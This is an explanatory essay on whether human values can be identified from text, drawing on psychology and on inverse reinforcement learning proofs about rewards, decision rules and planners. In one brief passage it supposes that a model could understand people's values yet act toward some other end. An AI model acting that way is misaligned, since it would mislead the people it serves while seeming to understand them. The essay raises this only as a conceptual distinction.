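# Can human values be identified from text?

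## The problem: inferring a hidden cause from a partial record

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people want or value. Much of the current work concerns large language models, programs that learn from trillions of words of text to predict how a passage continues. People's values help to cause what they do, feel and write, so this text contains evidence of many people's values. Whether that evidence is enough to infer the values is a question of identification, a term from statistics and econometrics. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) surveys more than two dozen uses of the term and starts from what is "knowable from unlimited amounts" of a given type of data. For human values, the question is whether a reader with unlimited text of the same kind might still have two different accounts of what people value and no way to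 choose between them.

### What "human values" may refer to

"Human values" can mean several things, and text could be enough to identify one but not another. The narrowest meaning is a person's choices. Economists who use revealed preference theory infer what people want from what they choose, and much alignment work does the same. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls approaches that treat preferences as basic "preferentist" and argues against them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that preferences combine values with everything else that influences a choice, including addiction.

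Stated preferences, the answers people give when asked, are limited in a different way because people can rank options only by what they are shown. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on AI alignment, describes an AI system that shows a person pictures from two possible worlds. In one world, a genocide is under way in an obscure country, but the pictures happen not to show it. The person ranks the two worlds about equally, despite preferring the one without the genocide. The person cares about the state of the world, most of which nobody sees directly, but the ranking reflects only the pictures.

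Psychologists usually mean something broader by "values." Shalom Schwartz's theory, the one psychologists use most, defines them as goals that hold across situations and guide how people perceive and act. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, list 19 values, including "hedonism," "face" (keeping up one's public image and avoiding humiliation), and "benevolence-caring" (devotion to the welfare of one's own group). Schwartz arranges the values by the motives they share. *Personal Values Associated with Prosocial Decisions* explains that they form four larger groups, with openness to change opposed to conservation, and the pursuit of one's own interests opposed to concern for others.

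A more demanding candidate is what a person would endorse on reflection. Some theorists appeal to "laundered" preferences, which have the effects of bias removed. Others appeal to preferences about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that every such correction brings in an outside judgement, because someone has to decide which influences count as distortions, and a record of preferences does not contain that decision. Philosophers also disagree about what kind of thing a value is.

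Alignment researchers seldom say which candidate they mean. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, scored 94 papers on value alignment against a list of questions drawn from philosophy and the social sciences. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, but 90% treated values as measurable. Preferences were bound to come up often, because Smart and colleagues sampled papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four well-known works, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles. The annotators also agreed only 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defined value, compared with 88.8% on whether it treated values as measurable, so the 79% is less reliable than the 90%. Still, it would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion that most of the literature leaves values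 undefined.

### From a value to a trained model

Suppose we want to identify values in Schwartz's sense, which are lasting goals. Such a value influences an act only when the situation activates it, and attitudes and context often mediate its effect, according to earlier research summarized in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*. Skimina and colleagues looked for the link between values and acts in everyday life. Seven times a day for a week, they asked people what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and how important each of nine values had been to them at the time. They collected 9,416 acts from 374 people and found that the values were related to the acts in ways that made sense.

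The same authors describe "value-ambivalent" acts, which make this sort of inference difficult because they can spring from opposite values in different people. One donor may give out of concern for strangers and another out of a wish for standing. Across a population the two connections can cancel, so that the act correlates with neither value even though a value motivates every instance of it. Groups also differ in how they express a value. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* mentions a finding that people in Turkey value equality as much as people elsewhere do, but value equality between the sexes less. People also care about far more than their actions can show, since they never have occasion to act on many of their concerns, so an observer has to extrapolate from a small sample. de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind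 and the Structure of Human Values*. Feelings fill some of the gap, since a person can grieve over things they could not affect, but a feeling enters a written record only if somebody reports it.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested how accurately people report the reasons for their choices. Participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent, or two films, each with nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these weights with the ones that best fitted their choices. The correlation for each person averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Earlier studies typically found 0.40 to 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*. Participants also reported their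 weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices and could earn money for accuracy, which suggests that people know something about their own reasons beyond what they could guess from their behaviour.

That is better than the older psychological literature would suggest, but the task made accurate reports easier by naming the attributes in advance and asking about them straight after the choices. Ordinary writing does neither. People were also much less accurate about their method of choosing than about the weights. Only 40% had weighed up all the attributes and added them together. The rest used short cuts, and their descriptions of those short cuts matched the fitted models only weakly. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* restates a distinction made by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who held that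 people often err about why they feel or do something but much less about what they feel. If so, text is better evidence of people's feelings than of the causes of those feelings, which include their values.

Most of what people say and think never reaches a corpus, a stored collection of text. Developers commonly start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that the archive leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media, and that younger men wrote a disproportionate share of its text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one multilingual corpus built from the archive has 2.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English but only 600,000 of Javanese, and that a well-known English corpus leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American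 news. Even a complete and balanced archive would show reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them.

Developers then discard most of the archive. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, examined a standard filtered dataset that keeps about 1% of Common Crawl (2.1% by their own count on a sample). A filter for English alone keeps 28.2%. They trained models of various sizes on the raw sample and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtering, while larger models that trained for long enough did best on the raw text. They measured how well the models predicted text, which is a different task from recovering anyone's values. Still, the result means that a developer with enough computing power can undo this loss by training on the raw text, although that can't restore what people never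 wrote down.

Training has two broad phases. In pretraining, the model is given an incomplete stretch of text, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, with every stage of its development published. In the second phase, developers train the model on examples of good answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that score well more likely. Human raters, other language models or both may judge which answer in a pair is better. Human judgments are a second source of evidence about values, separate from the corpus.

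Knowing what someone values is different from being motivated by it. A swindler may understand a victim's hopes very well and have no wish to further them, and a model could likewise predict what people of a certain outlook will write or choose while its own behaviour serves some other end. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, makes a related distinction between a system's objectives and the information that passes between the system and the people it serves, and argues that improving one does not guarantee improving the other. Identification concerns only knowledge, so even a proof that text fixes people's values would not show that any system acts on them. Nor would a model's bad behaviour show that its training text lacked the information.

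### What more data can and cannot settle

Suppose a resident writes letters against a plan to fell a wood, which would destroy wildlife and let in noise from a road. Suppose also that the strength of the objection in the letters equals the weight the resident gives to wildlife plus the weight given to quiet. The total is 4 if the weights are 3 for wildlife and 1 for quiet, and also if they are 1 for wildlife and 3 for quiet. Reading more letters would give a more exact estimate of the total, but it would never show which of these two sets of weights the resident holds.

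The weights are a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes them directly but they help cause what people do observe. The pairs (3, 1) and (1, 3) are observationally equivalent because they predict exactly the same letters. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind determine it uniquely, and partially identifiable if such data only narrow it to a set of candidates. The weights here are partially identifiable, since the letters rule out (5, 5) but leave every pair that adds up to 4. Their sum is identifiable under the general rule that Dufour and Hsiao (2008) give in *identification*, which is that a function of the unknowns can be identified if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent cases.

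The remaining ambiguity matters for some purposes and not others. The sum of the weights is enough to predict the resident's view of another plan to fell the whole wood. It is not enough for a plan that spares the animals but lets in the noise, because a resident with weights (3, 1) would object with strength 1 and one with weights (1, 3) with strength 3. A single letter about that plan would therefore reveal the weights, while any number of further letters about felling would not. The same problem can arise whenever someone fits a hidden quantity to people's judgements and gives it a name. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a component which predicts people's comparisons well need not correspond to a stable value, and recommends checking it on new questions and with the people concerned.

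Lack of identification is a different problem from a shortage of data, though the two are easy to confuse. From three letters, an observer might estimate the sum as 3.5, and thirty more letters would bring the estimate closer to 4. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) treat the two problems separately for a person who has to trade one type of mistake against another. They work out under what conditions the person's decisions identify the trade-off, and separately how many decisions an observer must see to estimate it to a chosen precision. Lewbel puts identification logically before estimation, because no estimation method can converge on a value that the data do not determine.

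The other problem is misspecification, a wrong assumption about how the data arose. Suppose people exaggerate on paper, and a resident whose weights add up to 2 writes as though they added up to 4. An observer who takes the letters at face value will conclude that the total is 4, and will grow more confident in that wrong number with every further letter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat misspecification as a separate problem from ambiguity, and they doubt that anyone will ever have a model of human decisions that is free of it. The observer can't avoid the problem by making no assumptions, because the letters are evidence about the weights only under some assumption about how weights turn into letters. As Lewbel points out, identification always requires a model of how the data arose.

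### The formal setting

Most proofs about inferring what an agent wants assume a simplified world called a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, which depends only on the present state and action. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to the step from state s, by action a, to state s′, and represents what the agent wants. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent's total discounted reward is R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1.

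A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is the most that anyone could learn by watching the agent. The behavioural model is an assumption about how the agent's reward function, which represents what it wants, leads to its policy, including any mistakes it makes. Inverse reinforcement learning uses this model to infer a reward function from observed behaviour.

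*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) represents a data source as a function f that maps a reward function to the data it would produce. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are observationally equivalent when f(R₁) = f(R₂). If g can be computed from f's output alone, so that g(R) = h(f(R)) for some procedure h, then f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), so nothing computed from the data alone can distinguish observationally equivalent reward functions.

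If a corpus does not distinguish two accounts of what people value, no model that learns from the corpus alone can distinguish them, however large the model is. If a model does seem to favour one account, the difference must come from something else, perhaps assumptions in its design or human judgements in its later training. However, ambiguity in behaviour does not by itself prove ambiguity in text, because people write about more than what they have done. Two people who would act alike in every state may still describe different feelings and give different reasons.

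## Proofs about inferring rewards from behaviour when the decision rule is known

Suppose an observer has watched an agent for long enough to know its policy exactly. The observer also knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the behavioural model, or decision rule. Nobody knows this much about a real person, but the case is a good place to start because if this observer can't work out the reward function, nobody could do it from less of the same kind of evidence.

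### Why optimal behaviour is not enough

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the complete set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, a reward function R belongs to this set when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R is the list of rewards, one for each state. P_π is the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, P_a is the corresponding table when it takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect starting from each state. The condition therefore means that the agent can't gain by taking some other action once and then going back to its policy.

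If every state has the same reward, the expected total is the same from every state, so the left side is zero and every policy satisfies the condition. An agent with this reward has no reason to prefer one outcome to another, so any behaviour is optimal, including what the observer saw.

Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that watching an agent in more environments can't rule out indifference, because a constant reward is consistent with any series of observations. A method that always recognised indifference would misjudge some agents that do care, since an indifferent agent might act just like them. Amin and Singh set this problem aside, along with the choice of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so they treat the two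 lists as equivalent. The ambiguity that matters is between rewards that would lead to different behaviour in another environment.

### Three decision rules

Most proofs assume one of three decision rules. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then continues acting. An optimal policy uses only actions with the highest Q.

An agent with a Boltzmann-rational policy makes mistakes, but makes larger ones less often. It takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where β is a positive number and Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent would expect if it took action a in state s and chose perfectly from then on. If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time when β = 1 and 99% of the time when β = 5.

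A maximum-entropy policy, also called an entropy-regularised policy, maximises reward plus a bonus at each step equal to λ times the entropy of the agent's choice. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. It is 0 when one action is certain and log 2 for a fair coin flip. The policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). This is the same form as the Boltzmann rule, but Q here accounts for the agent's later randomness and the resulting bonuses.

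A noisy agent's behaviour is more informative than that of an agent that always takes the better option, because its choice frequencies show how strongly it prefers an option as well as which one it prefers. A maximum-entropy agent with a constant reward would choose evenly among its actions, so uneven frequencies rule out a constant reward. But the observer needs to know λ, because doubling both λ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged.

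Economists interpret the same mathematics differently. In their "dynamic discrete choice" models, the agent always takes the best option, but private shocks change how good each option looks at the moment of choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that both models produce exactly the same data if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution. Kang also notes that the economists Magnac and Thesmar had established the central negative result in economists' terms by 2002.

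### Any value function fits the behaviour

That result appears for maximum-entropy agents in work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Set λ = 1 to keep the formulas short, and let the reward r(s, a) depend on the state and the action. Let V(s) be the most the agent can expect from state s onwards, bonuses included. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

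where E[V(s′)] is the average of V over the possible next states. In each state the agent chooses its probabilities so as to maximise the average of Q plus the entropy. The solution is π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)), where the sum runs over all actions a′, and the maximum it achieves is V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)). Combining the two gives log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Now substitute for Q and rearrange:

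r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows everything on the right except V. Behaviour rules out no candidate for V, so it does not determine the reward. Any function v of the state can be used in place of V to define a reward. Under that reward, r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] equals log π(a | s) + v(s). The exponential of this is π(a | s) times exp(v(s)). Summing over actions gives exp(v(s)), because the probabilities add up to 1, and the logarithm of that sum is v(s). So v satisfies the equation that defines V, and because γ is below 1, it is the only function that does. The agent with this reward therefore has v as its value function and π as its policy.

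Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, we have nk rewards to find. The policy supplies k − 1 independent probabilities in each state, or n(k − 1) in all. This leaves n numbers free, one value of v for each state.

Suppose there are two states and two actions, "stay", which keeps the agent in its current state, and "move", which takes it to the other. Let γ = 0.5, and suppose agents A and B both choose their actions by flipping a fair coin, so that log π(a | s) is −0.69 for every action in every state. Agent A has v = 0 in both states, while agent B has v = 10 in state 1 and v = 0 in state 2.

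| State and action | A's reward | B's reward | B's discounted value of the next state | B's total Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay | −0.69 | 4.31 | 5 | 9.31 |
| State 1, move | −0.69 | 9.31 | 0 | 9.31 |
| State 2, stay | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| State 2, move | −0.69 | −5.69 | 5 | −0.69 |

B's reward for staying in state 1, for instance, is −0.69 + 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 4.31. In each state B's two totals are equal, so B chooses between its actions with equal probability. A does too, because its total is −0.69 for every action. B earns 5 more by leaving state 1 than by staying, but its future is then worth 5 less, a trade-off that A doesn't face.

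If γ is changed to 0, both agents consider only immediate rewards. A still stays or moves with equal probability. B moves in state 1 with probability exp(9.31)/(exp(9.31) + exp(4.31)), or 99.3%, and stays in state 2 with the same probability. Observing the agents at γ = 0.5, for however long, could not have revealed this difference.

An action can be attractive in itself or because of where it leads, and the policy shows only the combined effect. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) give an everyday example in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. Someone who goes from one place to another may like the destination or dislike the place they left.

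### What restores identifiability

Cao and colleagues also proved that a second set of observations can separate the two, provided both sets come from agents with the same reward. Suppose the observer sees B at γ = 0 as well as at γ = 0.5. The choices at γ = 0 show that moving out of state 1 earns a reward 5 higher than staying. The coin flip at γ = 0.5 then means that, after discounting both by half, the future in state 1 must be worth 5 more than the future in state 2, so v(1) − v(2) = 10. This determines all four rewards, except that the same constant could be added to each without ever changing these agents' choices.

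Two discount factors are not always enough to identify the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition for agents in the same environment. If the transition table of each other action is subtracted from that of one chosen action and the differences are stacked, the resulting matrix must have rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. This means that a function v of the state has the same expected next value under every action, from every state, only if v is constant. The example meets this condition because staying and moving give the same expected next value only if v(1) = v(2).

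Behaviour in two environments with different transition probabilities can also identify rewards up to a constant, even with a single discount factor. If an attempt to move fails half the time in the second environment, A still flips a coin there, but B moves out of state 1 with probability 0.84 and out of state 2 with probability 0.16. Together with the original coin flips, these probabilities determine B's rewards up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues give a general condition for any two environments and discount factors. It uses a matrix formed by placing I − γ₁T₁ beside I − γ₂T₂ for each action, where T₁ and T₂ are that action's transition tables in the two environments, and stacking the rows for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. For three agents in three environments, the required rank is 3|S| − 1.

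Environments seem to meet this condition easily if their states have no special structure connecting them. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair met it. In a grid of 100 squares, changing how often moves went astray was enough, as was changing only the discount factor. An observer who has to estimate the transition probabilities faces a harder task, because small errors can change the rank of a matrix. The proof then requires a safety margin that grows with the error.

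Observing more agents can't reveal a reward that depends only on things the agents don't affect. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value and not on what the agent does, as with the weather. Adding a reward that depends only on the weather, such as −3 whenever it rains, changes the expected total for every course of action by the same amount. The agent's choices therefore stay the same in every environment, even if the climate differs between environments. An observer can learn from someone's umbrella that they dislike getting wet, but not how much a rainy day lowers their spirits whatever they do. Much of what people care about is beyond their influence, including most distant events and the whole of the past.

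A known deadline can help identify the reward. With a fixed number of steps and nothing to gain after the last one, the final choice depends only on the immediate reward, so A and B would act at the last step as they do at γ = 0. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour over such a period identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same throughout. The result requires that the observer knows what the end is worth, that the agent can reach every state in a common number of steps, and that its possible actions vary enough in how much time they lead it to spend in each state.

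If the reward may change over time, this advantage disappears. Shehab and colleagues show that each time step then adds its own free function v. To choose among the candidate rewards, they look either for the one that changes least often or for one built from few features. They have an efficient method that always finds the minimum number of changes. But the candidate with the fewest changes is only the simplest one, and choosing it would make an agent whose wants really did change often look steadier than it is.

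### Choosing the environments, or assuming more

Experimenters can often choose what to observe, as when a psychologist redesigns a mouse's maze. Amin and Singh studied how much this freedom helps a learner infer the reward of an optimal agent, assuming the reward depends on the state. If the learner can impose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions, it needs only a small, logarithmic number of environments to learn as much about the reward as behaviour can reveal, apart from its units and the case where the reward is constant. If the learner has to choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

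Those results concern optimal agents. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study maximum-entropy agents and how inference improves with the number of demonstrations. They assume that the expert has the same reward in every environment, that this reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the amount of randomness in the expert's choices is known. Their method first collects demonstrations from each available environment in turn, then from whichever is expected to be most informative. The loss from acting on the inferred reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In other environments, a further error can remain however many demonstrations are collected, because the available environments may not reveal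 every part of the reward.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on 100 random mazes, with simulated experts that followed the assumed rule exactly. A version without the opening round did as well after 20 demonstrations as a method that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often picked mazes in which every goal was walled off. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could still reach.

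Assumptions can take the place of extra observations. If the reward depends only on the state, the coin flips in the example are enough. Staying and moving must then give the same reward, so v(1) = v(2), and only a constant reward is possible. Economists often assume instead that they know the reward of one action in every state. Kang's example is a study of when to replace bus engines, whose model included the cost of replacement. Kang calls this assumption a normalisation and not a restriction, because it can accommodate any preferences. That is right as long as conditions stay the same. But suppose an observer of B sets the reward for staying to zero in both states. The coin flips then imply that moving is also worth zero, so the observer mistakes B for A and wrongly predicts more coin flips at γ = 0. The assumption is safe only if the observer knows what staying is worth.

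Limiting the reward to a few known features is another option. Rolland and colleagues used a 400-state model of a firm's investments, in which productivity varies independently of the firm's choices. They couldn't identify the reward without restricting it, but when they assumed it was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, observing two agents was enough to recover it exactly.

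### Ranking kinds of data by what they miss

Skalse and colleagues compare behaviour with other kinds of evidence about rewards. For each data source, they work out which changes to a reward function would leave the data the same, making the old and new functions observationally equivalent. One source is at least as informative as another if every change that leaves its data the same also leaves the other's data the same.

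The two most important kinds of change are potential shaping and what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. The freedom in Cao and colleagues' formula is potential shaping with Φ equal to −v. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. It doesn't arise for Cao and colleagues because their rewards depend only on the state and action.

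A walk is equally likely to end in sun or rain. One person values the walk at 5 in either weather, and another values it at 10 in sun and 0 in rain. Both expect a value of 5, so they will make the same choices about walking as long as the chances stay even.

The table lists sources from most to least informative, assuming unlimited data from one environment. "Noisy" means that the more two courses of events differ in total reward, the more likely a person is to pick the better one, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

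| Data source | Changes to the reward that it misses |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of events | Only changes to steps that can never happen |
| Noisy comparisons between complete courses of events from the start | Shaping in which Φ is equal in all starting states; changes to steps the agent can never reach |
| Actions of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy agent | Any shaping; any redistribution between outcomes; changes to steps the agent can never reach |
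| Actions of an optimal agent | All of these, and other changes that keep its best actions best |

Comparisons do well partly because the top row allows very fine ones, such as a single step against nothing at all. Their success also depends on noise in the person's choices, because someone who never errs reveals only the order of their preferences. Someone who prefers outcome X to Y and Y to Z might value them at 3, 2 and 0 or at 10, 2 and 0. Offered a choice between Y for certain and an even chance of X or Z, they should take Y with the first set of values and the gamble with the second. Error-free comparisons between outcomes can therefore miss information about the strength of preferences that even an optimal agent's behaviour would reveal.

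Combining two sources of data leaves less ambiguity about the reward than either does alone if their ambiguities differ. But Skalse and colleagues found that most of the sources they studied leave much the same ambiguities in any one environment, and they recommend collecting data from several environments.

### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Shaping and redistribution never change which of two policies has the higher expected total reward, so long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Skalse and Abate conclude that the actions of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy agent are enough to rank all policies correctly in the environment where the observer saw them. The actions of an optimal agent are enough to find the best policies but usually not to rank the rest. For example, if someone always takes the first of three routes to work, we can't tell from that which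 of the other two they would take if the first closed.

Prediction in a new environment is much less secure. If rain becomes nine times as likely as sun, the walk is still worth 5 to the person who doesn't mind the weather, but only 1 to the person who values it at 10 in sun and 0 in rain. If staying at home is worth 3, the first person should go out and the second should stay at home. Skalse and Abate proved that if the transition probabilities change at all, even in a single state, a data source that misses redistribution can't guarantee the correct optimal policy. The same is true of a source that misses shaping when the discount factor changes, unless the agent's actions don't affect what happens next. In both cases, rewards that fit the data can be as far apart in the new environment as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows.

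A tiny change can have such a large effect because the candidates include enormous rewards that cancel out. Someone who valued the walk at 1,000 in sun and −990 in rain would also expect 5 at even chances, but if the chance of rain rose to 51%, the expected value would fall to −14.9. These theorems are about the worst candidate, so an observer with good reason to exclude such extreme values would face smaller errors after small changes.

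Rewards that depend on outcomes also weaken the case for combining environments. The theorems of Cao and colleagues and of Rolland and colleagues require r(s, a) to be the same in both environments. But if a person values the sun, the reward for going on a walk is an average over the weather, so it changes with the climate even though the person's values don't. Comparing discount factors in a single climate wouldn't help either, because behaviour there depends only on the average reward.

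Prediction doesn't always require full identification, though. Rolland and colleagues proved that if observing an agent in a new environment would reveal nothing more about its reward, every reward that fits the earlier observations gives the right policy there. They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent about. The agent's actions don't affect the wind, so the reward stayed ambiguous however many agents they observed. After they had observed four agents, each in a different wind pattern, further agents revealed nothing new, and a policy trained on the inferred reward was optimal in a wind pattern they hadn't used.

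### What a corpus would have to be like

A large body of text describes many people acting in many circumstances, but this variety of agents and environments is not enough for the proofs that combine agents. Those proofs also require the agents to share a reward, because the observer subtracts one agent's behaviour from another's, and the unknown reward cancels only if it is the same for both.

Suppose a corpus describes one person who cares about the future and flips a coin in both states of the example, and another who ignores the future and almost always leaves state 1. If they share a reward, it must be B's. If their rewards are separate, the coin-flipper may be as indifferent as A, and the other person's behaviour is no evidence either way. Each additional person with a separate reward adds an unknown value for every state, and nobody else's behaviour can narrow those values down.

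A less demanding assumption might be enough. If everyone's reward were a weighted sum of the same known features, with weights that varied by person, one person's behaviour in one environment could suffice. This would work whenever no shaping other than a constant could be written as a weighted sum of those features. But we would have to know the features first, and for human values, finding them is a large part of what the inference was meant to do.

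Long records of a single person, such as a lifetime of letters, avoid the need for different people to share a reward. Rolland and colleagues suggest something similar for a single agent that adapts as its environment changes. But the person's values would have to stay the same over the years, or at least rarely change, for the reason Shehab and colleagues give.

The observer would also have to know what options each person had, where each option was likely to lead, and how much the person cared about the future. Written accounts often leave these details out. For example, someone may write in a letter that they turned down a job but not say what else was on offer. Without those details, the observer can't write down the equations that would separate liking the choice from liking what it led to.

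## Proofs about telling values apart from mistakes and false beliefs

Someone who eats a slice of cake may want it, may want to stay healthy but lack the willpower to refuse, or may think the cake is good for them. If an observer knows the person's decision rule, meaning how their wants turn into actions, the main remaining ambiguity is whether they want an action for itself or for what it leads to. But nobody knows people's decision rules, so the observer has to infer both the rule and the wants. That is much harder, because the same action can come from pursuing one want well or a quite different want badly.

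### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, biases and weaknesses. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

They assume the observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person in more environments adds no information. Even so, behaviour rules out no reward function. For any reward function R, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π, so the pair (p, R) is compatible with π.

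An assistant acting for this person could therefore do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem, proved by Everitt and colleagues in 2017, that whatever the assistant does, under some candidate reward function it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose. This is because if R is a candidate, so is −R. Suppose total reward under R can range from 0 to 10 and the assistant's policy earns 4, which is 6 less than the best. Under −R, the best possible total is 0 and the policy earns −4, which is 4 less than the best. For any policy, the two losses add up to 10, so one of them must be at least 5, half of the worst possible loss.

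Three compatible pairs are especially simple, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. The table shows these pairs for someone who always eats cake at parties and fruit at home.

| Planner | Reward | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for cake at parties and for fruit at home, 0 for anything else | The person is fully rational and always does what they want |
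| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for cake at parties and for fruit at home, 0 for anything else | The person is fully anti-rational and always does what they want least |
| Indifferent: returns the same policy for every reward | 0 for everything | The person wants nothing and acts as if by reflex |

All three pairs predict every action correctly. More realistic accounts also have an alternative that predicts the same behaviour. If −p is the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its negative, then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. So an account in which a person values illness but pursues it badly can predict exactly the same meals as one in which they value health but give in to cake at parties.

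### Whether simplicity can settle it

When several theories fit the data equally well, the usual advice is to prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a given language that outputs a description of the thing in question. Their proof has two steps:

- Given a program for any compatible pair, a short addition that applies the planner to the reward turns it into a program for the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
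- Given a program for the policy, a short addition turns it into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. The degenerate pairs are therefore not much more complex than the policy.

Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small constant more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Flipping the signs of a planner and its reward also adds little complexity, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person's values from their exact opposite.

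Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. One reason is that a realistic account has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic account would have to give the size of this effect for each person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and that some people change their minds after hearing an argument. A realistic account would therefore contain information that is not in the behaviour, because it would also reflect the judgements of whoever wrote it.

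The conjecture matters because the proof shows only that simplicity doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs, not that it favours them. Priors based on program length typically halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so an explanation that is 30 bits shorter than another starts out about a billion times as probable, even if 30 bits counts as a small constant. If people's brains choose actions by running something like a planner on something like a reward, the shortest program for their behaviour might do the same, and the realistic pair could then be simpler than the degenerate ones. Even then, the version with both signs flipped would be only slightly longer, so the choice between someone's values and their opposite would depend on a small difference in length.

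The result also depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the single symbol 0 could stand for the realistic pair, while every other pair needed an enormously long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which the additions they use are short. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, since finding the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison. However, "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

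Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Counting running time doesn't exclude the indifferent account, which runs about as fast as the policy does. The greedy account is slower, because scoring each possible action means computing the person's policy again, but Armstrong and Mindermann show how to speed it up by letting the planner read the program that computes the reward. Counting only the reward's complexity favours a reward of zero, and counting only the planner's favours the greedy planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures, such as the indifferent account in half of all situations and the greedy account in the rest. Their case is weakest here, because they don't prove that these mixtures are simpler than a realistic pair.

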